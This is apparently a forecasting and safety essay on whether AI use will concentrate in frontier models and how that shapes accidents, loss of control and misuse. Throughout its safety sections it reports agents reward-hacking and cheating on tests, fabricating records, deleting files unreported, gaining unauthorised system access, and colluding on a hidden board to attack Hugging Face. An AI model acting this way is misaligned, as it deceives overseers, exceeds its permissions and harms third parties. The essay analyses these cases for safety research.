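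Overall, the frontier has 23% of tokens and 75% of spending. The resemblance to OpenRouter's November figures is no confirmation of the model, because those figures helped to set λ. The example is useful as a starting point for changing one input at a time:

| Change | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 75% | Mixed |
| Lead halves to 0.2 | 13% | 60% | Mixed |
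| Lead doubles to 0.8 | 52% | 91% | Concentrated |
| More demanding work (80%, 15%, 5%) | 26% | 78% | Mixed |
| Simpler work (20%, 30%, 50%) | 17% | 68% | Mixed |
| Price ratio falls to 3 | 52% | 76% | Concentrated |
| Price ratio rises to 20 | 12% | 74% | Mixed |
| λ of 1.87, with each θ raised by 1.2 | 8% | 46% | Tiered |

The lag enters through the lead, which doubles if followers take twice as long or if the frontier moves twice as fast.

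Cutting the price ratio from 20 to 3 quadruples the frontier's share of tokens but hardly changes its share of spending, because with λ near 1 the extra volume roughly makes up for the lower price. A price war among frontier developers could therefore concentrate usage at the frontier without increasing their revenue.

The mix of work has little effect on the frontier's share while the lead is small. Raising demanding work from half to 80% of tokens adds three percentage points to that share. If the lead doubles, the frontier gets 61% of tokens with the more demanding mix and 35% with the simpler one. Estimating what customers will do with AI therefore matters more for forecasters who expect a wide lead.

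Cascades, by contrast, reduce the frontier's share of tokens. If customers moved 40% of each model's work to the cascade from the earlier worked example, that share would fall from 23% to 19% in the starting case and from 52% to 35% in the case with a doubled lead. The second drop would turn a concentrated market back into a mixed one.

### Probabilities for November 2027

This forecast is for the frontier's share of paid use on OpenRouter in November 2027. A model counts as frontier if it scores within three points of the best model on Artificial Analysis's index on November 1. A typical model version loses half its share in about thirteen weeks, so nearly all of today's models will see little use by then. A low frontier share would therefore reflect customers' recent choices rather than slow upgrading.

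One transparent method is to give each of the three uncertain inputs a low, middle and high value, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and apply the rule to all 27 combinations.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ (with its matching θ) | 0.69 (2.7) | 1.1 (3.4) | 1.87 (4.5) |
| Lead | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Price ratio | 3 | 10 | 20 |

The range for the lead is not extreme. Zhang and colleagues found that the frontier's lead over the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 standard deviations at the start of their data to 0.39 in spring 2026. A price ratio of 3 is close to the ratio of costs per task that AISI measured between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2.

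The 27 combinations give a 58% chance of a mixed market, 27% of a concentrated one and 16% of a tiered one (rounded). Every tiered result comes from the high value of λ. Raising the probability of that value from 25% to 50% would double the chance of a tiered market to 31%.

These figures need some adjustment. The main reason to raise the probability of tiers is that the model has only two grades of AI, while real customers can also buy mid-priced models such as Sonnet and Terra, which take spending away from the frontier without being cheap. Closed models received about 74% of OpenRouter's spending in November, so frontier models would need about two thirds of that money to have half of the total. Nobody has published a breakdown that shows whether they get that much. Concentration is also less likely because of cascades and because developers with large leads tend to charge more, but faster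 progress at the frontier makes it more likely.

| Outcome in November 2027 | From the 27 combinations | Adjusted forecast | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 27% | 23% | 10–35% |
| Mixed | 58% | 50% | 40–60% |
| Tiered | 16% | 25% | 15–35% |
| Most tokens but a minority of spending at the frontier | 0% | 2% | under 5% |

The last outcome could happen if a cheap open-weight model came within three points of the leader and most customers adopted it, while expensive specialised or older models kept the revenue. An open-weight model that close to the leader would more likely make the market concentrated, since its tokens would count as frontier tokens. If the cutoff were five points, Kimi K3 would already have counted as a frontier model, and the probability of the concentrated outcome would be perhaps 35%.

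The forecast also varies by market. By Ramp's broad count, frontier models made up 45% of the tokens that American businesses bought from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the chance of concentration in that market by late 2027 is about 50%.

### AI that speeds up the leader's research

All of this assumes the lead changes slowly. It could grow quickly if developers' models do more and more of the research on the next model, because the developer with the best model would then also have the best researchers.

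Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is an attempt to track this. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the measurements, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means that the AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

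The rise is striking even if one distrusts a model's ratings of its own work, but a share of tasks does not measure speed. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The actual speedup could be higher, since Claude also helps with the rest, or lower, since people still have to check its work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster with AI in August, but not yet twice as fast.

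Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. METR (2026) concluded in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that a staff survey on model use gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR had much better access for its October assessment, but reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

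The remaining human work may limit the speed-up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three futures, which The Decoder summarises as a stall, continued gains under human direction, and AI that fully improves itself. Anthropic places itself in the second, and human review of code has already become its bottleneck. Thomas Kwa of METR uses a rise of about eightfold in Anthropic's code output to examine how much such bottlenecks limit the work, though some colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold rise means either that the bottleneck is less restrictive than in this example or that much of the extra code is for ideas that would not have been worth trying before.

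Claude may also be getting better at the other work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice was at least as good 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing well at single steps is easier than directing a project for months, but people had expected this kind of judgement to remain a bottleneck.

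### Whether the advantage lasts

Faster research widens the lead only if followers don't speed up too. The best evidence on how quickly they catch up comes from 47 releases that each moved their developer well ahead of its previous position relative to the leading developers. Zhang and colleagues found that the average lead fell from 0.51 standard deviations in the month of the release to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after twelve. That is a logarithmic decay rate of 0.74 a year (90% interval 0.17 to 1.42).

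A leader that gains ground as fast as it loses it keeps a steady lead, equal to its research edge divided by the decay rate. With a decay rate of 0.74, maintaining a lead of 0.4 requires an edge of about 0.3 standard deviations a year over what followers achieve on their own. If AI doubled that edge, the lead would eventually reach 0.8, but it would be only about 0.6 after one year. In the example with three kinds of work, the frontier would then have 37% of tokens. Feedback of this size would push the market towards concentration but probably would not make it concentrated by November 2027.

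The result is very sensitive to the decay rate. The same edge of 0.3 would eventually support a lead of 1.8 standard deviations if the decay rate is at the bottom of its interval, but only 0.2 if it is at the top. A lead of 1.8 would be enough for the frontier to take nearly all the tokens. The leads were also measured against an average of the top five developers, not against open-weight models, and they come from a period when AI did much less of the research.

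Several things could make an AI-driven advantage last longer than past ones. AI researchers need computing power, and the leaders have the most. A developer can also use a model internally for months before rivals can distil it. And unlike people, AI agents don't change employers and take their methods with them.

On the other hand, a developer that sells its best model also sells research assistance to its rivals. Followers with good open-weight models can automate their own work too, even if less well. So far, one developer has led persistently but has not pulled away. Anthropic had the most revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks in Zhang and colleagues' data, but its share kept moving between a third and two thirds, and its typical frontier release came a week after a rival's. Leaks seem likely to keep the lead below 0.8 for the next year. That argument would be weaker if a developer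 stopped selling its best models, although those models would then also drop out of the use that the forecast measures.

### If customers have enough capability

Saturation lowers θ, because customers run out of uses for better models. The formula depends on θ and the lead only through their product, so halving every θ cancels a doubling of the lead. If both happened, the frontier would still get 23% of tokens and 75% of spending. This is a reason not to predict concentration from research feedback alone, since the lead could grow while most customers stop noticing the difference.

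Revenue growth so far is hard to reconcile with saturated demand. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Higher revenue also pays for more computing power, which helps these companies stay ahead. However, new customers and new uses can produce this growth even if each existing customer cares less about quality than before, and the revenue includes sales of the companies' cheap models. The growth therefore shows that demand for AI as a whole has not saturated, but doesn't establish the same for the best AI.

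Saturation in simple requests alone is more plausible, but setting θ to zero for those requests in the example would lower the frontier's overall share of tokens by less than one percentage point. Saturation would change the outcome only if it also occurred in coding.

### How far to trust forecasts of AI

In October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated the speed of AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Events that the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

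Some forecasts were far too low. Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue at the end of this year, and the companies reached $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. However, Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for frontier companies may turn out too high, and most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment.

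Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI found that a survey's median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) and on a test of AI research skills. It was too low by about 13 points on simple computer tasks and by 20 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The clear errors were still all underestimates.

Faster progress improves followers as well as leaders, and market shares depend on the difference between them, so faster progress than expected does not imply a higher share for the frontier. It does affect how large a lead a given lag represents. Todd traces many of his errors to assuming something halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, when the faster trend in fact continued. A forecaster who converts a five-month lag at 1.03 standard deviations a year, an average since 2024,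 may be underestimating the pace in the same way. The high value for the lead, 0.8, therefore deserves a weight of as much as 25%, even though the measured lead has been shrinking.

The result can also depend on how a question is worded. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. One of this year's hits was the prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard. Kimi K3 did so in July, on a single leaderboard for web development. The prediction was correct as worded, but it would have badly misled anyone who read it as a forecast about overall capability.

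### Signs to watch

The most informative event would be a large price cut on a frontier model with no simultaneous release. If a 20% cut raises the model's tokens by more than 25%, its revenue has gone up and λ is probably above 1. Customers adjust slowly, so the response is best measured after three months, and relative to the rest of the market's tokens to allow for overall growth. Several such cuts with a strong response would move the forecast towards tiers if the price gap then returned to normal. A lasting cut to around three times the followers' price would instead move it towards concentration.

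Other signs of concentration would be:

- The gap between closed and open-weight models on Epoch's index grows from about 8 points towards 16.
- The open-weight lag on private benchmarks or long tasks passes a year.
- New leads take longer to fade than they did in 2024–2026, especially at developers whose models lead much of their research.

Tiers would become more likely if mid-priced models from Anthropic and OpenAI began to earn more than those companies' flagships, or if coding customers stopped moving to each new frontier release. A rise in the open-weight share of tokens is equally consistent with a mixed market and a tiered one, and only data on spending on individual models can distinguish them.

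Three questions would test the main parts of the forecast. Each uses the version of the index current on the day it names.

| Question | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| In November 2027, will models within three points of the top score on Artificial Analysis's index on November 1 process more than half of OpenRouter's paid tokens? | 25% |
| Will the same models receive more than half of OpenRouter's spending that month? | 73% |
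| On November 1, 2027, will the best open-weight model on Epoch's index score below the best closed model that was publicly available on February 1, 2027? | 20% |

The first two probabilities follow from the table of outcomes. A yes to the third question would mean that the open-weight lag had passed nine months, up from an average of about six by the same strict comparison in early 2026. The chance of a concentrated market in 2028 should then rise to at least 40%, unless frontier prices had also risen.

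## Comparing the two outcomes on accidents and loss of control

To compare the two markets fairly, suppose AI does the same total amount of work in both. In one, four frontier systems do nearly all of it, and in the other, forty mid-level systems share it. An accident can start with one system acting against the people who run it, with an error that many systems or copies share, or with systems that are harmless alone but do damage together. The worst accident is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct AI systems or shut them down.

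### One system acting against its operators

Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and operators did not intend. A capable misaligned system can do more damage than a weak one before anyone stops it, partly because people leave it to work alone on longer tasks. The same applies to lesser misbehaviour such as cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that cheating could do more harm as models improve, even if they don't cheat more often, because they may find methods that are harder to detect.

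Until now, the main protection against catastrophe has been that models aren't capable enough to cause one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The three METR researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

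Records of real misbehaviour fit that judgement. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in these cases, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR thinks agents are far from having shown that they can keep a rogue copy running against a determined effort to shut it down.

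This argument favours mid-level systems, because their limited capability will protect people for longer, though perhaps only for months. Even if they lag the frontier by a year rather than four to six months, the mid-level models of late 2027 will be more capable than the ones METR reviewed. The delay is useful if developers spend it learning how frontier models fail and fixing the same faults in weaker ones, but they may not have much time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment with far more access to Anthropic's data, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

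Customers' choices may also have little effect on the most dangerous systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the misalignment it considers is less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through use inside the company, where models work on their own successors. If the four frontier developers keep running their best models internally, a market in which customers buy mid-level models removes only part of the risk. Such a market would reduce the developers' revenue, which might slow the next model, but the current one would still be in use.

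The concentrated market has a clear advantage in testing, because each developer can spread the cost over more customers. Suppose both markets have the same total revenue and a thorough testing programme costs $50 million per system. Testing four systems would cost $200 million, while testing forty would cost $2 billion, so developers in the tiered market would probably test each system less.

Few small developers could afford to search for incidents on the scale that Anthropic has. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the cases. Anthropic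 then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no others as serious. However, Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August, so a large budget does not guarantee quick detection.

Customers can't easily make up for poor testing by giving stricter instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 frontier models 23 security tasks and found that cheating accounted for 37.1% of the passes. The harshest warning reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and warnings made four models cheat more. Developers therefore have to fix most of the remaining problem.

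### Whether cheaper models behave worse

The case for concentration would be stronger if cheap models generally misbehaved more than expensive ones. The broadest recent evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

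| Model | Price or type | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 per million input tokens | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Closed | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed, older than Opus 5.5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Open-weight | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
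| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed, older than Gemini 4 | 62.8% |

Price explains little of the variation in cheating rates. Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra and cheated almost as rarely, and Opus 5.5 matched Fable at half the price. Google's cheap Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon, but the differences between developers and between generations are larger. Opus 5, which led Artificial Analysis's index earlier in the year, cheated over three times as often as its successor. The intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of models with similar scores could easily change, but chance can't explain the gap between Astra and Grok.

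Older tests also found large differences among leading models. *Benchmark Shows AI Agents Will Game Their Own Metrics When Under Pressure* describes a test in which 12 frontier models were given performance targets that conflicted with proper conduct. Misconduct rates ranged from 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71.4% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In one case, a trucking agent with a target for on-time deliveries fabricated drivers' rest records.

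Comparisons of smaller models are just as mixed. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* found that GPT-5-mini consistently cheated once a task became impossible, while Llama 4 Maverick, also an inexpensive model, rarely did. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* trained models to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%, and cheating generalised further in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. A more capable model may generalise bad behaviour from its training as well as good behaviour.

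A low score on one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early set of programming tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Astra took unauthorised actions more often than two older, cheaper OpenAI models in simulated security tests. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such actions, so the result shows what the model attempts rather than what customers would see.

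Open-weight models are more likely to be a class that behaves worse. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst on Gray Swan's test, although Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash did even worse. Four models are too few to settle the question. A market of forty systems would also include many that no independent group has tested. Gray Swan's cheating test covers 20 models, while OpenRouter listed 651 a year ago.

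The effect on total harm depends on which models do the work. If frontier systems cheated at Astra's rate and mid-level ones at Hydrogen's, 1,000 runs would produce 8 cheats in the concentrated market and 186 in the tiered one. The concentrated market would then be worse only if a frontier cheat did more than 23 times as much damage on average. But if Fable did the frontier work and Sol did the mid-level work, the frontier would cheat nearly four times as often, and any extra damage per cheat would make the concentrated market even worse. These averages are useful for comparing ordinary accidents but much less so for loss of control, which a single failure by the most capable system may be enough to cause.

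### The same error everywhere

When a few AI systems do most of the work, one flaw can affect much of the economy on the same day. A mild example is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which made it flatter users and encourage bad decisions. OpenAI (2025) writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released the update after its other tests looked good. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

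Both the flaw and the repair reached a huge number of people. Nobody can recall an open-weight model this way, because each company that downloaded it has to replace its own copy. Even with closed models, a repair doesn't always reach everyone at once, because business customers often stay on an old version, as GPT-4o's continued popularity in Datadog's data shows. A developer can only force them to move by shutting the old one down.

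To calculate what diversity adds, suppose ten systems share the work equally, and each has a 1% chance per year of a serious flaw that stops all its work.

| Market | Chance that at least one system fails | Chance that all work fails | Average share of work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ten systems with independent flaws | 9.6% | Almost zero | 1% |
| Ten systems, with a tenth of each one's risk shared by all | 8.7% | 0.1% | 1% |
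| One system, tested well enough to cut its risk tenfold | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With several independent systems, failures are more frequent but smaller, and customers can switch to another system while one is being repaired. If a tenth of each system's failure risk is common to all of them, all work is only a tenth as likely to stop at once as it is with one ordinary system. But a single very well-tested system is equally unlikely to stop all work, and it loses less work on average. The case for many systems therefore depends on how similar their errors are.

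Diversity can be valuable even when the shared system is more accurate. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two companies that hire from the same pool in a random order. Each can rank candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own independent human judgement. If both use the algorithm, the second company hires the next candidate on a list with the same mistakes, whereas if they judge independently, the second company adds new information about the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in some cases the algorithm is more accurate and each company does better by using it, whatever the other does, yet both make worse hires on average than if neither used it.

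The theorem shows only that this can happen. A sufficiently accurate algorithm makes both companies better off. Candidates also risk being rejected by every employer, which average hiring quality doesn't measure. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, all three will reject one qualified applicant in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, and one in ten if their mistakes are identical.

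Real models fall between these extremes, but they are closer to sharing the same failures than their number suggests. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models with the same developer or architecture, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different developers.

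*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and also found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. In both markets, this weakens the common safeguard of having one AI check another's work. Four frontier systems might therefore provide much less than four independent opinions.

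Adding systems helps less and less if their errors are correlated. Under a standard formula, n systems with a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two average out errors as well as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent systems. With a ρ of 0.3, four systems are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones and forty to only 3.1. With a ρ of 0.1, the figures are 3.1 and 8.2. A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat ten times as many models as ten times as much diversity. Nobody has measured ρ for serious accidents, and correlations measured on multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute.

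Distillation is one reason to expect a high correlation, since a model trained on another's outputs can copy its mistakes along with its skills. How much it copies seems to depend on how closely related the two models are. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and trained a second only on number sequences the first had written. The second model's preference for owls rose from about 12% to about 60%. The effect largely disappeared when the two had different base models. A hidden fault might therefore spread easily among the many models that companies adapt from one open-weight original, and less easily from an American model to a Chinese one built separately. Mistakes visible in the training text could still spread in both cases.

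Gray Swan's results suggest that distillation copies good conduct less reliably than capability. If Z.ai and Moonshot did train on American models, as US agencies have claimed of several Chinese developers, their own models did not pick up the low cheating rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models. But those latest models are only weeks old, so the two developers probably trained on earlier ones, which may have cheated more often.

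Some shared failures come from similar training methods or tools rather than copying. AISI links to incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta went beyond their limits during security tests. The same outside partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases. Forty developers who relied on one test supplier, cloud provider or software library would still share a point of failure.

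### Harmful interaction among many systems

A market with fewer models doesn't necessarily have fewer agents. If four models do the same work as forty, each runs as more copies, and those copies can interact. The largest known case of harmful interaction involved agents from a single developer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated for six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

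According to Faisal, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, or about 58 each. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) notes that together they pursued goals none could have achieved alone. This weakens the argument that mid-level systems are safe because each is less capable. It also weakens the argument that a few systems are easier to watch, since OpenAI ran all these agents and had meant to keep them apart.

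Experiments have begun to show how bad behaviour spreads among AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Even agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% copied it, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. The habit carried over to a new problem with no shared record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

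In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Suppose seeing one neighbour cheat causes the whole 42-percentage-point difference. If each agent's work reaches two others, each cheat leads to 0.84 more on average, and cheating dies out. If it reaches three, each cheat leads to 1.26 more, and cheating spreads. The true threshold may differ, because some agents will have had several cheating neighbours.

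This arithmetic is one argument for a mixture of models. If half of the agents ran on models that never copied a cheat, a cheat that reached three other agents would lead to an average of only 0.63 new ones, and the behaviour would die out. The resistant agents would protect the others, as vaccinated people slow an epidemic. But a market of forty models would contain more models likely to start cheating. Vaid's experiments also used only frontier models, so they don't show how readily mid-level models copy cheats.

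Other interactions depend more directly on how different the agents are. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures into three kinds. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents meant to compete may collude. In one of the paper's experiments, language models trained on different countries' driving rules failed to let an ambulance pass in roughly three quarters of trials, compared with about one in twenty for models without that training. Forty separately trained systems would probably have more such misunderstandings than four.

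Collusion could be a larger danger with few systems, because copies of one model reason alike and may reach the same plan without much communication. A copy checking another's work may also be inclined to accept the same excuse the other copy did. Conflict depends mostly on whose interests the agents serve. Two companies that use copies of the same model to negotiate still want different things, so having fewer models doesn't remove the reasons for conflict.

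However, testing is harder with many systems. Four models can form 10 different pairs, counting a model paired with a copy of itself, and forty can form 820. Developers could test all 10, but nobody is likely to test all 820 each time a model changes, and larger groups have far more combinations. Most harmful interactions in a tiered market would therefore first appear after deployment.

Tomašev, Franklin, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general ability might first appear in a network of specialised agents that pass tasks to one another, even if no single agent has it. A company's agent might hire one agent to find data, another to analyse it and a third to act on the results. Tests and capability limits applied to each model separately would then miss what the group can do.

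They propose regulating exchanges between agents through controlled markets, where agents have lasting identities, reputations and auditable records, with automatic brakes to halt dangerous cascades. The proposal is largely untested, and the July incident shows how hard it is to keep agents to approved channels. Four developers could agree on such rules more easily than forty. In a tiered market, gateways such as OpenRouter might enforce the rules instead, because they already carry the traffic of hundreds of models. But these gateways have no control over agents that people run on their own machines.

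## Comparing the two outcomes on misuse, defence and concentrated power

People can also use AI to do harm on purpose. The shape of the market matters more for some of these harms than for others. Some attacks need only a certain level of capability. In others, attackers and defenders both use AI, and the side with the better system has the advantage. A market that gives defenders better systems may also give a few owners too much power.

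### Fixed thresholds and contests

Suppose a model must score 100 on some index before it can help a novice carry out a particular attack, and nobody has a defence. The attack becomes possible once the attacker can get any model that scores at least 100, whether the frontier is then at 101 or 150. That model could account for a thousandth of the world's tokens and still be enough.

If the attack is instead a break-in that defenders can prevent by finding the same flaw first, the outcome depends on how far ahead the defenders are. The table below compares two invented markets in which defenders use the best model available and attackers use the best one they can download.

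| | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' model | 97 | 125 |
| Attackers' model | 95 | 105 |
| Attack that needs a score of 100 | Not yet possible | Possible |
| Defenders' lead | 2 points | 20 points |

The narrow range is safer against the attack with a fixed threshold, and the wide range is safer in the contest. Biological attacks are probably closer to the first case, because defenders can't vaccinate a population quickly, even with a better model. Software security is closer to the second, since defenders can sometimes install a patch within a day. The narrow market's advantage is also temporary. If its models gained 15 points a year, the downloadable one would pass 100 in four months.

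The frontier's market share doesn't show which situation a country is in. In the forecast for 2027, a lead of 0.8 standard deviations made concentration likely. That lead could mean a lag of about nine months, or less than five if the frontier was moving twice as fast. A price war could also concentrate use at the frontier without changing the lead. Concentration therefore helps against misuse only if it comes with a longer lag.

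Defenders also have to use the better models. OpenAI and Anthropic charge 80 times as much for their top models as for their cheapest, and a small hospital that buys a cheap one may have no advantage over an attacker with a good open-weight model.

### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments can't keep a fixed capability out of circulation for long. A policy aimed at the most advanced models has to follow only a few huge training runs, but one aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more developers every year because that capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's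 *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly argues that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

Toner instead proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a frontier model showing a dangerous capability and that capability becoming widely available. Governments could use this time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, or help the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. She offers these as sketches, since she isn't an expert in either field. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm from a given level of diffusion, because diffusion gets harder to control as the number of developers grows.

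Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying wide release, and better forecasts can lengthen it by letting defenders start preparing earlier. Suppose a laboratory recognises a danger two months before it releases a model, and an open-weight model matches the laboratory's model five months after release. Defenders then have seven months. If hospitals need a year to replace their vulnerable systems, they are exposed for five months. Recognising the danger three months earlier would cut their exposure to two months. Delaying the release by three months would have the same effect only if followers depend on the released model to catch up.

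Toner concedes that buffers may be too short. She wrote that a capability often takes a couple of years to go from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip, but Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that it takes 6 to 12 months, at least on benchmarks. Faster progress also makes a buffer of the same length harder to use. If each new danger takes a year to prepare for, defenders have two programmes running at any time when dangers appear every six months, and four when they appear every three. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Toner does not extend the argument to loss of control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

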